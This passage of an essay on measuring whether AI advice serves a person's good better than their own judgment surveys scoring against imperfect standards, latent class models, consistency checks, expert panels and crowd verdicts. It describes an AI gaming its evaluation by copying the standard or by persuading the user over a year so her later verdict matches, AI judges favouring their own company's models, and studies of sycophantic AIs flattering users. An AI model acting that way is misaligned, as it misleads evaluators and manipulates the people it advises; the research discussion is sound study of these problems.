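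Beating the person can be easy, so a standard should also compare the AI with a simple rule. Xu and colleagues trace the finding that models can out-predict experts to the psychologist Paul Meehl, who in 1954 compared experts' informal predictions with simple formulas that used a few numbers. The rule based on what most Americans want predicted patients' choices as well as their relatives did. A rule for career decisions might be "don't resign without six months' savings", or "if you are torn, make the change", which has some support from a large coin-toss experiment. If such a rule scores as high as the AI, the AI's score is no evidence that it has picked up anything specific to Maya, and she could follow the rule without the AI.

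### Scoring with an imperfect standard

Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether leaving would be better for someone than staying, and assume that it has a right answer even though nobody can look it up. Let a be the probability that a judge gets it right, where the judge may be the AI or the person, and let s be the probability that the standard does. Assume also that their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. They are then both right with probability a × s and both wrong with probability (1 − a) × (1 − s). With only two possible answers, two wrong answers match, so the judge's expected score is:

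score = a × s + (1 − a) × (1 − s)

Suppose the standard is right 75% of the time, the person 70% and the AI 80%. The person scores 0.525 + 0.075 = 0.60, and the AI scores 0.60 + 0.05 = 0.65. The AI is ten percentage points more accurate but scores only five points higher. Even an AI that was always right would score only 0.75, because it would lose a mark whenever the standard was wrong.

The formula can also be written as (1 − s) + a × (2s − 1), so the measured gap between two judges is the true gap multiplied by 2s − 1. That multiplier is a half when the standard is right 75% of the time and a fifth when it is right 60% of the time. At 50% the gap disappears, and below that the ranking reverses.

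This is fairly good news for the three-step argument. If errors are independent, a researcher doesn't need to know how accurate the standard is, because any standard more accurate than a coin toss will rank the two judges correctly given enough decisions. But the number needed may be very large. Detecting a gap half the size takes roughly four times as many decisions, and a lead of five over 100 decisions could easily be luck.

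If the researcher knows s, they can work backwards from the score to the judge's true accuracy. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019) found seven such methods in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, their systematic review of how medical researchers evaluate tests without a gold standard. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a version for AI judges marked against human labels. Uncorrected marks measure agreement with the human annotator, but a researcher who knows the human's error rates can recover the judge's, provided the two sets of errors are independent given the true answer. Medical researchers sometimes know their standard's error rates because they can compare it with a better test, but nobody knows how often career counsellors are right about what is good for nurses.

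### Shared errors

Suppose the AI has learned to copy the standard and gives the same answer 95% of the time, whether or not that answer is right. It scores 0.95. But the standard is right only 75% of the time, so the AI is right 72.5% of the time. It gets 0.95 × 0.75 = 0.7125 from copying correct answers and 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125 from departing from wrong ones. A person who is right 80% of the time, with errors independent of the standard's, scores 0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.65. The study ranks the AI 30 points above the person, even though the person is more accurate.

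The general formula has one more term:

score = a × s + (1 − a) × (1 − s) + 2c

Here c is the extra probability that the judge and the standard are right together, beyond what independence would predict. They are also wrong together more often by the same amount, so c counts twice. An AI that was right 72.5% of the time with independent errors would have scored about 61%. The other 34 points come from copying. If the person had shared errors with the standard as much as the AI did, the extra term would have been equal for both and the ranking would still have been correct. The ranking fails when one judge resembles the standard much more than the other does.

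An AI can get the same undeserved advantage by influencing the standard to match its own answers. Suppose the standard is Maya's own verdict a year later, and the AI spends that year telling her how wise she was to stay. If the AI and the person are each right 70% of the time and the standard 75%, both should score 0.60. If the AI can make the standard match its answer in a random fifth of cases, its score rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.68, though its advice is no better.

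Shared errors are a serious problem when one AI marks another. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested ten AI judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors, which meant that the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. In up to 28% of comparisons, one system came out significantly better only when the analysis ignored the shared errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges on a panel got the same 51 questions wrong, when independent errors would have produced less than one such question. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges inflated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer correct when it makes the same mistake. Some judges also significantly inflated the scores of models from their own company. All three papers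 could detect the problem because they used questions with known answers.

A human panel is not necessarily safer. Language models learn from text that includes writing by counsellors and therapists, so an AI probably shares more of their mistakes than Maya does. But a model can improve on the experts it imitates. Xu and colleagues cite a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg in which a simple model trained to mimic experts' predictions predicted better than the experts did. One explanation is that the model kept their general approach but not their lapses on bad days. An AI trained on counsellors' advice might surpass them in the same way, but measuring its agreement with them could not show this, and it would keep any mistake that was part of their general approach.

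Xu and colleagues propose a way to certify that a model is better than people when the true answers are unknown. If equally good annotators agree with each other on 64% of cases, and each is more likely to be right when the others are, each can be right on at most 80%, the square root of 0.64. The method uses the model's rate of agreement with the annotators' combined answers as a minimum for its accuracy, and certifies the model if that minimum is above the people's maximum. On 10,000 pairs of sentences, where the task was to decide whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, the average annotator could be right on at most 90.4%. A model called SemBERT agreed with the combined labels on 91.9%, and the method gave over 99.9% confidence that it was better.

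The minimum is valid only if, when the combined answer is wrong, the model is more likely to be right than to repeat the mistake. The copying AI is far from meeting this condition because it repeats 95% of the standard's mistakes, yet the method would put its accuracy at 95% or more. Xu and colleagues checked the condition on a task of naming the most common colour or shape in an image, and they recommend collecting a few true answers to check it elsewhere. Nobody can collect true answers about whether nurses should have stayed. The method also compares the model with the average annotator, so at best it would rank the AI above a typical counsellor, and Maya would not be in the comparison.

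### Where the AI and the person disagree

When Maya and the AI give the same answer, any standard gives them the same mark, so the whole difference between their scores comes from the cases where they disagree. In the example where the person is right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, they disagree on 38 decisions in 100 if their errors are independent. The AI is right in 24 of these and the person in 14. So even an AI that is clearly better overall would be wrong in more than a third of the cases where it contradicted the person.

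A standard's overall accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on the decisions where the AI and the person disagree. Suppose they agree on 60 decisions out of 100, and the standard is right on 55 of those and on 20 of the other 40. It is right 75% of the time overall, but it does no better than a coin toss on the disputed decisions, so it cannot rank the two. This is a realistic problem because disputed decisions are likely to be the difficult ones. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, note that doctors' errors also tend to cluster, because some patients are easy to diagnose and others are borderline.

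Sending only the disputed decisions to a better panel resembles what medical researchers call discrepancy analysis, in which patients get a third test only when a new test disagrees with the reference. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues report that this method is usually inadvisable because it gives biased estimates of accuracy. The first two tests can agree and both be wrong, and nobody rechecks those patients. Some researchers now retest a sample of the agreed cases as well.

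This bias does less harm when the aim is only to rank an AI against a person, because decisions on which the two agree cannot change who is ahead. The better panel would still have to be independent of the AI. Counting disputes won also gives every dispute equal weight, however important it is. An AI that was right in 24 disputes about evening classes and wrong in 14 about divorce would have the better record, but few people would want to rely on it for decisions about their marriage.

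### Combining several imperfect standards

If no single standard is good enough, several combined might be. The simplest method is a composite reference standard, which combines the results of several imperfect tests by a fixed rule. For Maya, the rule might count staying as good for her if the counsellors' judgment, her own later verdict or the questionnaire result is favourable.

*Bias due to composite reference standards in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Schiller, van Smeden and colleagues, 2015) examined this kind of rule, in which one positive result is enough, using chlamydia tests as an example. Each extra test catches more real infections but also adds false alarms, unless its positive results are always right. Suppose staying was bad for someone, and each of three measures has an independent 20% chance of wrongly rating it as good. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.8³,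 or about 49%. *Concerns about composite reference standards in diagnostic research* (2018) similarly found that adding tests can make a composite less accurate.

The AI's own verdict has to stay out of the composite, but leaving it out may not be enough. Schiller and colleagues found that a composite can overstate a new test's accuracy if the two tend to make the same errors.

Latent class models, a more sophisticated method, treat the right answer as a hidden variable and estimate each judge's accuracy from the pattern of agreement between judges. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) describes a classic version. The procedure starts with a rough guess at the right answer in each case, such as the majority opinion, and uses those guesses to estimate how often each judge makes each kind of error. It then revises the guesses,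 giving more weight to the judges who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the results settle. Dawid and Skene applied it to five anaesthetists' ratings of the same patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale.

Walter and Irwig explain that the method needs at least three judges for yes-or-no questions. Three judges can produce eight patterns of answers, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns, namely two error rates for each judge and the share of cases in which the right answer is yes. Two judges would give only three numbers for five unknowns.

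The method simplifies to basic algebra if each judge is equally accurate whichever answer is right. A judge with accuracy a has an edge of 2a − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. If two judges make independent errors, twice their rate of agreement minus 1 equals the product of their edges. In the earlier example, the AI and the person agree on 62% of decisions, the person and the standard on 60%, and the AI and the standard on 65%, so the three products are 0.24, 0.20 and 0.30. The square of the AI's edge is then 0.24 × 0.30 / 0.20 = 0.36. Its edge is therefore 0.6 and its accuracy 80%, which matches its true accuracy in the example, although the calculation used no answer key.

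The same calculation gives a badly wrong result for the AI that copies the standard. That AI agrees with the standard on 95% of decisions and with the person on 63.5%, while the person and the standard agree on 65%.

| Judge | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 80% | 65% |
| AI that copies the standard | 72.5% | 95% |
| Standard | 75% | 100% |

Because the AI and the standard agree closely, the model rates both as excellent and the person as the weak one. A researcher could not tell from the data that anything was wrong, because these estimates reproduce all three rates of agreement perfectly.

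Walter and Irwig describe a real case of this ambiguity. Three radiologists checked chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills for thickening of the lining around the lungs. According to the model, the second radiologist missed about 36% of cases, while the other two missed about 24% and 25%. The second also gave about three times as many false alarms. That radiologist may have been less accurate, or the other two may have made the same mistakes as each other. Maya could easily be in the second radiologist's position if the other two judges were an AI and the counsellors whose advice it had learned from.

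Statisticians can build models that allow for shared errors, but they need to know which judges share them. *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (Albert and Dodd, 2004) showed that a wrong assumption about this biases the results, and that with few tests the data may not reveal which assumption is correct. *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research* (van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues) found problems with the statistical checks researchers normally rely on. In simulations in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues, 2026), models that included the correct dependencies did much better than models that assumed independence, but information about the dependencies is often unavailable.

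In medicine, some of it can come from biology. Two tests for the parasitic disease visceral leishmaniasis both respond to antibodies, so researchers can reasonably expect them to fail on the same patients. For advice, a researcher might guess that an AI shares errors with professionals but would struggle to say how many. These models can still be worth using, because *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found that wrongly assuming independence does much less damage than treating an imperfect test as perfect.

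A deeper problem is deciding what the hidden variable is. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* notes that all the tests in a latent class model must correspond to the same underlying disease, and *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) argues that justifying the model's assumptions requires a clear definition of that disease. Counsellors who value achievement, a questionnaire about life satisfaction and a diary of moods may each be measuring something different. A model would still return an accuracy for each, but no one could interpret those accuracies without first choosing a theory of well-being.

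### Consistency checks

Another approach is to look for contradictions. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, start from rules that the right answers must obey, whatever those answers are. If an AI gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give the team at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. An AI that breaks such a rule has made at least one mistake, but the check does not show which answer is wrong.

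Researchers tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any human. Rotating a board with no pawns and no castling doesn't change who should win, but it occasionally changed the engine's estimate drastically. They also asked GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model, to make bail decisions about 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases, it refused bail but granted it when they made the suspect's criminal record worse.

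Similar checks would work on career advice. If an AI tells Maya to resign when she has two months' savings, it should not tell her to stay when she has twelve and nothing else has changed. Checks on forecasts can also measure inconsistency in money. Suppose the AI gives her a 70% chance of finishing the course and a 40% chance of not finishing it. If it would buy a £1 bet on each outcome at those odds, someone could sell it both bets for £1.10 and pay out exactly £1 whatever happened, making a certain profit of 10p. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) uses a more elaborate version, scoring a set of forecasts by the profit that a bettor could guarantee.

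Failing a check does not show that the AI knows less than the person. The chess engine Leela blundered on some boards but would still beat anyone who spotted the blunders. Passing is weak evidence too, because an adviser who told every nurse to stay would never contradict itself, even when the advice was wrong. Passing one check also doesn't guarantee passing others. When Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to consider each forecasting question together with its opposite, serious contradictions between the two fell from 10.9% to 2.9% of cases, but contradictions between rewordings of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

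Disagreements between judges also limit how accurate they can all be. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) describes a method for finding every set of marks that is logically compatible with the judges' answers, including sets in which their errors are correlated. In the simplest case, if Maya and the AI disagree on 40 out of 100 yes-or-no questions, they have made at least 40 mistakes between them, so at least one of them got 20 or more wrong. But the disagreements can't show who is more accurate, because the same 40 would occur if the AI were right every time or if Maya were.

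Consistency checks also assume that the right answer stays the same while the AI answers related questions. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not handle predictions that influence their own outcomes. The prediction "You will be glad you stayed" could easily do so if Maya hears it every evening from a system she trusts. And if what is good for her depends on what she wants, and that changes between January and June, an AI that changes its advice may have been right both times.

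## Agreement with experts

When nobody can look up the right answer, researchers often ask people who give advice for a living. Maya could consult several. A career counsellor knows how other nurses have fared after retraining, a financial planner can work out how long her savings would last, and a psychiatrist might notice that she is depressed rather than tired of nursing. An ethicist could help her think about what she owes her patients. All of them know something useful, but none is trained to judge what makes Maya's life go better.

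### Who counts as an expert

In an essay on well-being for Oxford University Press, the philosopher Anna Alexandrova says she thinks there are experts on the subject, but that they share their authority with other people. Scientists claim to know, for example, that unemployment and the loss of a partner are the hardest things to adapt to. Friends may see something the person can't. People also have some expertise themselves, because they make decisions about well-being every day. For example, Alexandrova's nine-year-old wants to post videos of his games online, and she has to weigh his creativity against early exposure to "likes" and anonymous comments. She can do that without a degree in psychology.

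If she is right, a panel from a single profession has authority over only part of Maya's question. The usual objection to such panels is that technical skill does not settle questions of value. The planner can tell Maya that retraining would cost her £40,000 in lost pay, but has no special insight into whether a job she likes better is worth that much to her. Planners could reply that they have watched hundreds of clients make similar choices and heard which ones regretted it. That is evidence, but Maya may care about different things than those clients did. Alexandrova accepts that professionals can make decent value judgments and says only that other people can challenge them, which seems about right.

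Knowing a subject does not guarantee good advice either. Scientific American's *Please Don't Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* describes experiments with a word-search game in which advice from top scorers helped players no more than advice from low scorers. In another study, students about to go on a speed date read either a factual profile of the person they would meet or another student's account of the experience. They expected the profile to be more useful, but those who read the account predicted their own reactions more accurately. A nurse who left the ward five years ago might therefore tell Maya more about what leaving is like than a counsellor would, but a panel of professionals would not include her.

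### Turning opinions into scores

The simplest way to use experts is to have them rate replies on a scale. Psychiatrists working with Jafari and colleagues scored each reply from one to five on eight criteria, including empathy, correctness and the severity of potential harm. Other researchers ask experts to rank several replies to the same person, so it doesn't matter if some experts are stricter than others.

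HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark for medical conversations, uses rubrics written by physicians. Each criterion in a rubric adds or subtracts a set number of points if the reply meets it (*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, 2025). Suppose a counsellor wrote a rubric for Maya that gave 5 points for asking about her savings, 3 for mentioning part-time courses and −4 for telling her to resign before she has a place on a course. A reply that asked about her savings but told her to resign at once would earn 1 of the 8 points available, or 12.5%. Real rubrics are longer. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench's method to grade Google's AI summaries of medical information, applying a median of 12 criteria to each summary. About 30% of all the criteria described content to avoid.

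Rubrics make marking more consistent, but the experts have to decide what a good reply contains before they see the replies. An AI that noticed something important about Maya that no counsellor had thought of would earn no marks for it.

Physicians cannot read every reply, so HealthBench uses GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to decide whether each reply meets each criterion. Its developers later checked those decisions against physicians' decisions. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark with 30 criteria for each of its 2,500 cases, pairs a general-purpose grader with a smaller model that physicians supervise. *InclusionMed* (2026) notes that a reply's length can bias automated graders, so it reports length-adjusted scores for HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 cases based on clinicians' queries.

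### Advice on self-discipline

Kumar and colleagues collected four replies to each of 50 posts from Reddit's self-discipline forum: the top-voted comment, another highly rated comment, and one reply each from GPT-4o and GPT-5. They recruited 161 raters online who were teachers, coaches and other advice-givers, and they call these raters experts only in a loose sense. Each rater read two posts, scored the replies on six qualities such as clarity and likely effectiveness, and ranked them by overall effectiveness and again by benefit over the following months. The raters didn't know which replies came from an AI.

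Both models beat both human comments. GPT-4o scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on every quality except sycophancy, where GPT-5 did a little better. Kumar and colleagues conclude that progress on general benchmarks does not automatically produce better advice, but the evidence is thin, since neither ranking showed a statistically significant difference between the two models. The evidence that the models beat the forum comments is more solid. GPT-4o kept its lead on 20 newer posts that it could not have seen in training, although three of the researchers did the rating themselves.

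A follow-up experiment raises doubts about what the raters were rewarding. The researchers had an AI revise the top-voted comments and GPT-4o's replies in two ways, once by looking for gaps on its own and once by following the original raters' suggestions. For overall effectiveness, 49 new raters from the same professions put the forum comments revised without suggestions first and those revised with suggestions last. Without suggestions, the AI had nearly tripled the average length of the comments, from 113 words to 317. With suggestions, the average stayed at about 120. The longer comments may have contained better advice, but the raters may also have just liked longer answers.

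### The New York Times ethicist

In a study published in 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o's advice on 50 moral dilemmas with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, a professor of philosophy and law at New York University who writes The Ethicist, a New York Times advice column. According to *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* in The Decoder, raters found the AI's advice more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced. But the raters were 900 people recruited online, Scientific American reported. The study therefore showed that lay people preferred an AI's advice to an expert's, but it did not show that experts agreed with the AI.

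Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, ran a similar comparison with GPT-4 and included a panel of academics and clergy. Eleven of these experts chose between Appiah's advice and the AI's without knowing which was which. They chose the AI's 55.5% of the time, compared with 59.6% for online participants and 51.3% for MBA students. With so few experts, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 75%, which is too wide a range to show that the AI's advice was better than Appiah's, or even as good.

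Presentation affects these judgments too. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* replies to an earlier study in which people preferred an AI's moral reasoning to that of undergraduates, and attributes that preference to style. Meincke and colleagues tried to limit the effect of style by showing GPT-4 an example of Appiah's writing to imitate. In their main experiment, with 642 online participants, people chose the AI's advice 53.7% of the time when they did not know the source and 46.8% when they did, although the advice was the same.

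Readers write to The Ethicist to find out what is right, which may not be what is good for them. Someone who does the right thing about a friend's infidelity, for example, may lose the friendship. So even if the AI had won decisively, it could still be a poor judge of what is good for the person asking.

### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of how far experts agree with each other is the percentage of cases on which they give the same verdict, but it can be misleading. Suppose two counsellors each approve 80% of an AI's recommendations. If they approved at random, without reading anything, they would both approve 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% and both reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they would agree on 68% by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

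kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the counsellors agree on 74% of the recommendations and chance agreement is 68%, kappa is (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.19. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. If each counsellor had approved only half the recommendations, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 74% would have given a kappa of 0.48.

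Kappa can also seem too low when raters agree on most cases. If both counsellors approve 95% of recommendations and agree on 92%, kappa is only about 0.16. The high rate of agreement may be all that a user cares about, but it is little evidence that the counsellors can tell a good recommendation from a bad one.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time on whether replies about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance were desirable. OpenAI calls this "fair" reliability. Its post does not include the share of replies that clinicians approved, and kappa depends heavily on that share:

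| Share of replies each clinician approves | Chance agreement | Kappa if they agree on 71% | Kappa if they agree on 77% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| 70% | 58% | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.09 | 0.28 |

The clinicians also found that an updated GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o. Random disagreement between raters would tend to hide such a difference rather than create one, so the clinicians probably did prefer the new model's replies.

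*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians about whether a reply met a criterion. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They said yes 77% of the time, so they would have agreed in about 65% of cases by chance. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore roughly estimated at a little under 0.4. Psychiatrists agreed even less when diagnosing major depression in field trials of the DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, where kappa was 0.28.

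Most of the variation in the physicians' verdicts was specific to the case, and only 2.4% came from some physicians being stricter than others. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of a split, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Counsellors might therefore agree more about Maya if they had more of her file, although missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas also had three AI models sort HealthBench's criteria, and by majority vote the models classified about 70% as normative rather than factual or procedural. The models agreed only moderately with one another (kappa 0.43), but if their classification is roughly right, value judgments play a large part even in medical rubrics.

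Differences in strictness mattered much more among the three psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues. On the quality "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", one of them gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 out of 5. This psychiatrist said in an interview that, to get a high mark, the AI had to remind the user explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if a reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. This more lenient psychiatrist gave 170 replies a 4, and the stricter one gave 163 of those a 2. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance, was −0.203 for this quality, so the three agreed less than chance would predict. They had all attended the same 90-minute training session but still applied different standards, and an average of their marks would not represent any one of those standards.

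Narrower questions may increase agreement. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), human raters reached substantial agreement when they judged replies to people with symptoms of psychosis against specific criteria that psychologists and psychiatrists had helped write. But the researchers list using specialist raters as future work. Their result shows that people can apply experts' criteria consistently, which is easier than getting experts to agree on the criteria.

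### An economic model as the answer key

Economists can avoid disagreement between raters by using a mathematical model as the expert. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) uses a life-cycle model, which calculates how much someone should spend, save and invest each year to get the most satisfaction from their spending over a lifetime. The model allows for uncertain pay, unemployment, investment returns and length of life.

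Researchers at MIT and Stanford asked about 1,000 American adults to write prompts seeking financial advice from an AI. They then simulated the lives of 1,000 people from age 22. For each year of a simulated life, a program picked a real prompt by someone in similar circumstances, replaced its figures with the simulated person's, and sent it to GPT-5.2. A second model converted the advice into amounts to spend, save and invest. Random events, such as a job loss or a fall in the stock market, then determined the person's situation at the start of the next year.

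This design has an advantage over most research on AI advice because it compares the AI's recommendations with what people do. A third of the survey respondents owned no shares, but over 99% of people who followed the AI would own some, in line with the economists' model. More than a fifth of respondents in every age group had less than $10,000 in savings and investments, while almost everyone who followed the AI would have a substantial buffer by 30. De Silva called the AI's guidance "better than the way many people make decisions" in an interview for *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice* (Blumberg, 2026).

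Comparison with the model also exposed mistakes in the AI's advice. After losing a job, people who followed the AI cut their spending by about half even when they had plenty of savings, whereas under the model they would have drawn on those savings. The AI also tended to recommend round numbers, with about 30% of its recommended savings rates being multiples of 10%. A more detailed prompt written by economists reduced both problems.

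The comparison with real people is less fair than it looks. The simulated people followed every instruction from the age of 22, and the researchers did not test whether real people would. The model also describes a person's situation with only seven variables, which include age, employment and savings but not children, debts or a home. Someone with little saved may have made a mistake or spent the money on something the model leaves out.

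The model also needs a measure of a person's patience, which economists express as a discount factor. A factor of 0.96, for example, means that satisfaction next year counts 96% as much as the same satisfaction now. Choukhmane and colleagues found that a factor of 1.044 best explained GPT-5.2's advice. That factor would suit someone who cared more about next year than this one. They suggest that the AI may be practising "a form of paternalism" by recommending more saving than people would choose under standard preferences, to protect them from saving too little. With the economists' prompt, the factor fell to 0.99.

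Whether the extra saving is good for people depends on why they save so little. If Maya keeps meaning to save and fails, a push might help her. If she would really rather have the money at 34 than at 74, the model can calculate how much that preference will cost her but cannot show that it is a mistake. An objective list theorist might call it a mistake, but would need an argument from outside economics.

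### Whether experts beat the person

An AI's agreement with counsellors shows that it knows Maya's good better than she does only if the counsellors themselves know it better than she does. On many factual questions, such as how a drug works, experts clearly know more than the people they advise. Their record is weaker on judgments about particular people. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians predicted suicide risk only slightly better than chance, and Choukhmane and colleagues cite research on human financial advisers that found poor advice, conflicts of interest and misconduct. Kumar and colleagues did not test whether their raters could judge a person's good better than that person could, and neither did Meincke and colleagues or HealthBench.

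Testing expert opinion would require some other standard, such as how people's lives later went, but a researcher who had that standard could use it to score the AI directly. Expert opinion might still be worth collecting as a quicker substitute, just as doctors use quick tests that researchers have validated against slower ones. Researchers would first have to validate it, which would be slow and difficult for decisions like Maya's.

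Agreement with experts, however good they are, cannot show that an AI has surpassed them, because the AI loses a mark whenever it is right and they are wrong. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that a medical ethicist trained by judging sample cases. At best, it could predict what that ethicist would advise, and it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed. HealthBench's automated grader agrees with physicians about as often as they agree with each other. It could be a better judge than they are, or a worse one that has learned their habits.

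Ratings and rankings do not have this limit, because people can recognise better advice than they would have given, just as chess players can admire a move they would have missed. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which physicians preferred a language model's answers to clinicians' answers on most criteria. But experts can only reward advice they can recognise as good. If the AI's advice to Maya depended on a pattern in years of messages that the counsellors had not read, they might rate it poorly because it seemed unfounded.

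A better test would include Maya's own judgment. Counsellors could compare her plan and reasons with the AI's advice and reasons, both written in the same style and at the same length, without knowing which were hers. If they regularly sided with the AI when it disagreed with people like her, that would be decent evidence that the AI knew more about things counsellors understand well, such as how often nurses finish retraining. It would be much weaker evidence that the AI knew better than Maya how much a free evening is worth to her.

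## Agreement with a crowd

Experts are few and expensive, but hundreds of people on a popular forum will judge a stranger's dilemma overnight for free, and researchers can download thousands of these verdicts. How much researchers can learn from them about a person's good depends on who the voters are, what they know about the person, and which question they think they are answering.

Voters on a forum pick the stories that interest them, know only what the poster wrote, and can often read other people's answers before giving their own. Researchers can instead pay people to rate advice meant for someone else. Kumar and colleagues did this, and their raters preferred AI replies to top-voted Reddit comments. Paid raters can work separately, but they have little reason to care what happens to the person and will probably never find out.

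People who have been in the same situation would make a more useful crowd, as the speed-dating study suggests. A hundred nurses who once considered retraining would know how their own choice turned out. Such people are harder to find, though, and those who volunteer may have unusually happy or bitter stories. Research on AI advice has relied mostly on forum voters and paid raters.

### AI and the Reddit verdict

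The best-known study of this kind is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026). It uses r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers asked 11 AI models to judge 2,000 posts on which the forum had sided against the poster. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

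The human figure is 0%, but only because the researchers picked posts where the forum had found the poster at fault. A program that told everyone they were at fault would have matched the forum perfectly. The test can therefore detect an AI that sides with people too readily, but a good score would not show good judgment. An earlier paper from the same group, *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), used 2,000 posts with each verdict. Its eight models cleared the poster in 42% of the cases where the forum had not, with a range from 18% to 65%. The group also presented the same conflict from each side in turn, a test that needs no crowd verdict. In 48% of conflicts, the models backed whichever side the user took. If only one party was at fault, at least one of those answers must be wrong.

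The forum's verdict is also an imperfect measure of what its readers think. In the preprint of the Science study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say they used the label in the top comment as a "proxy for ground truth". A comment can reach the top because readers agree with it, but also because it is funny or was posted early. The researchers report in the published study that their findings held up when they used paid crowdworkers' judgments instead, which makes this less of a worry.

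In a footnote to their preprint, Cheng and colleagues say that the human responses probably reflect prevailing American norms, and that they aimed to describe how common sycophancy is rather than to define ideal behaviour. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University argued in a letter to Science, quoted in Simanaitis's *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026), that highly rated comments may not capture how people talk in real life, where they flatter each other too. In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues accepted that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use the same AI as an adviser, a neutral outsider and an assistant. They defended theirs as the opinion of third parties with no stake in the conflict.

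### What flattery did to people

The same study included three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being a poster whom the forum had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI instructed either to take their side or to oppose them.

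People who got the affirming replies rated themselves 25% to 62% more in the right, depending on the experiment, and were 10% to 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. Yet they rated the quality of the replies 9% to 15% higher, and in the experiments with an AI adviser they were 13% more likely to say they would use it again.

Forum voters blamed the posters, while paid participants who imagined being the posters in the same disputes gave higher marks to replies that cleared them. Raters who were not playing a role might have marked the replies differently, but the result is a good reason to check what raters were told to imagine before trusting their ratings.

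It is harder to say whether the affirming replies were bad for the people who received them. In the experiment with real conflicts, no crowd had decided who was at fault, and the researchers had looked for situations in which reasonable arguments could support either party. The opposing AI treated the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" whatever they were, and there was no neutral AI for comparison. Some of the gap between the groups may therefore come from people who had done little wrong and apologised because an AI told them they should. The experiment is strong evidence that an AI's verdict changes what people intend to do, but it does not show which group ended up with better intentions.

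The forum's question, like those sent to The Ethicist, is about what is right rather than what is good for the poster. Making amends often benefits the person who does it, since most people need their friends and relatives, but a vote on who was wrong does not measure that benefit.

### When a majority is evidence

Suppose a forum did vote on the right question, and 700 out of 1,000 people told Maya that she would be better off leaving nursing. The classic argument for taking such a majority seriously is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to questions with two possible answers, one of them correct. If every voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and their errors are independent, then a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

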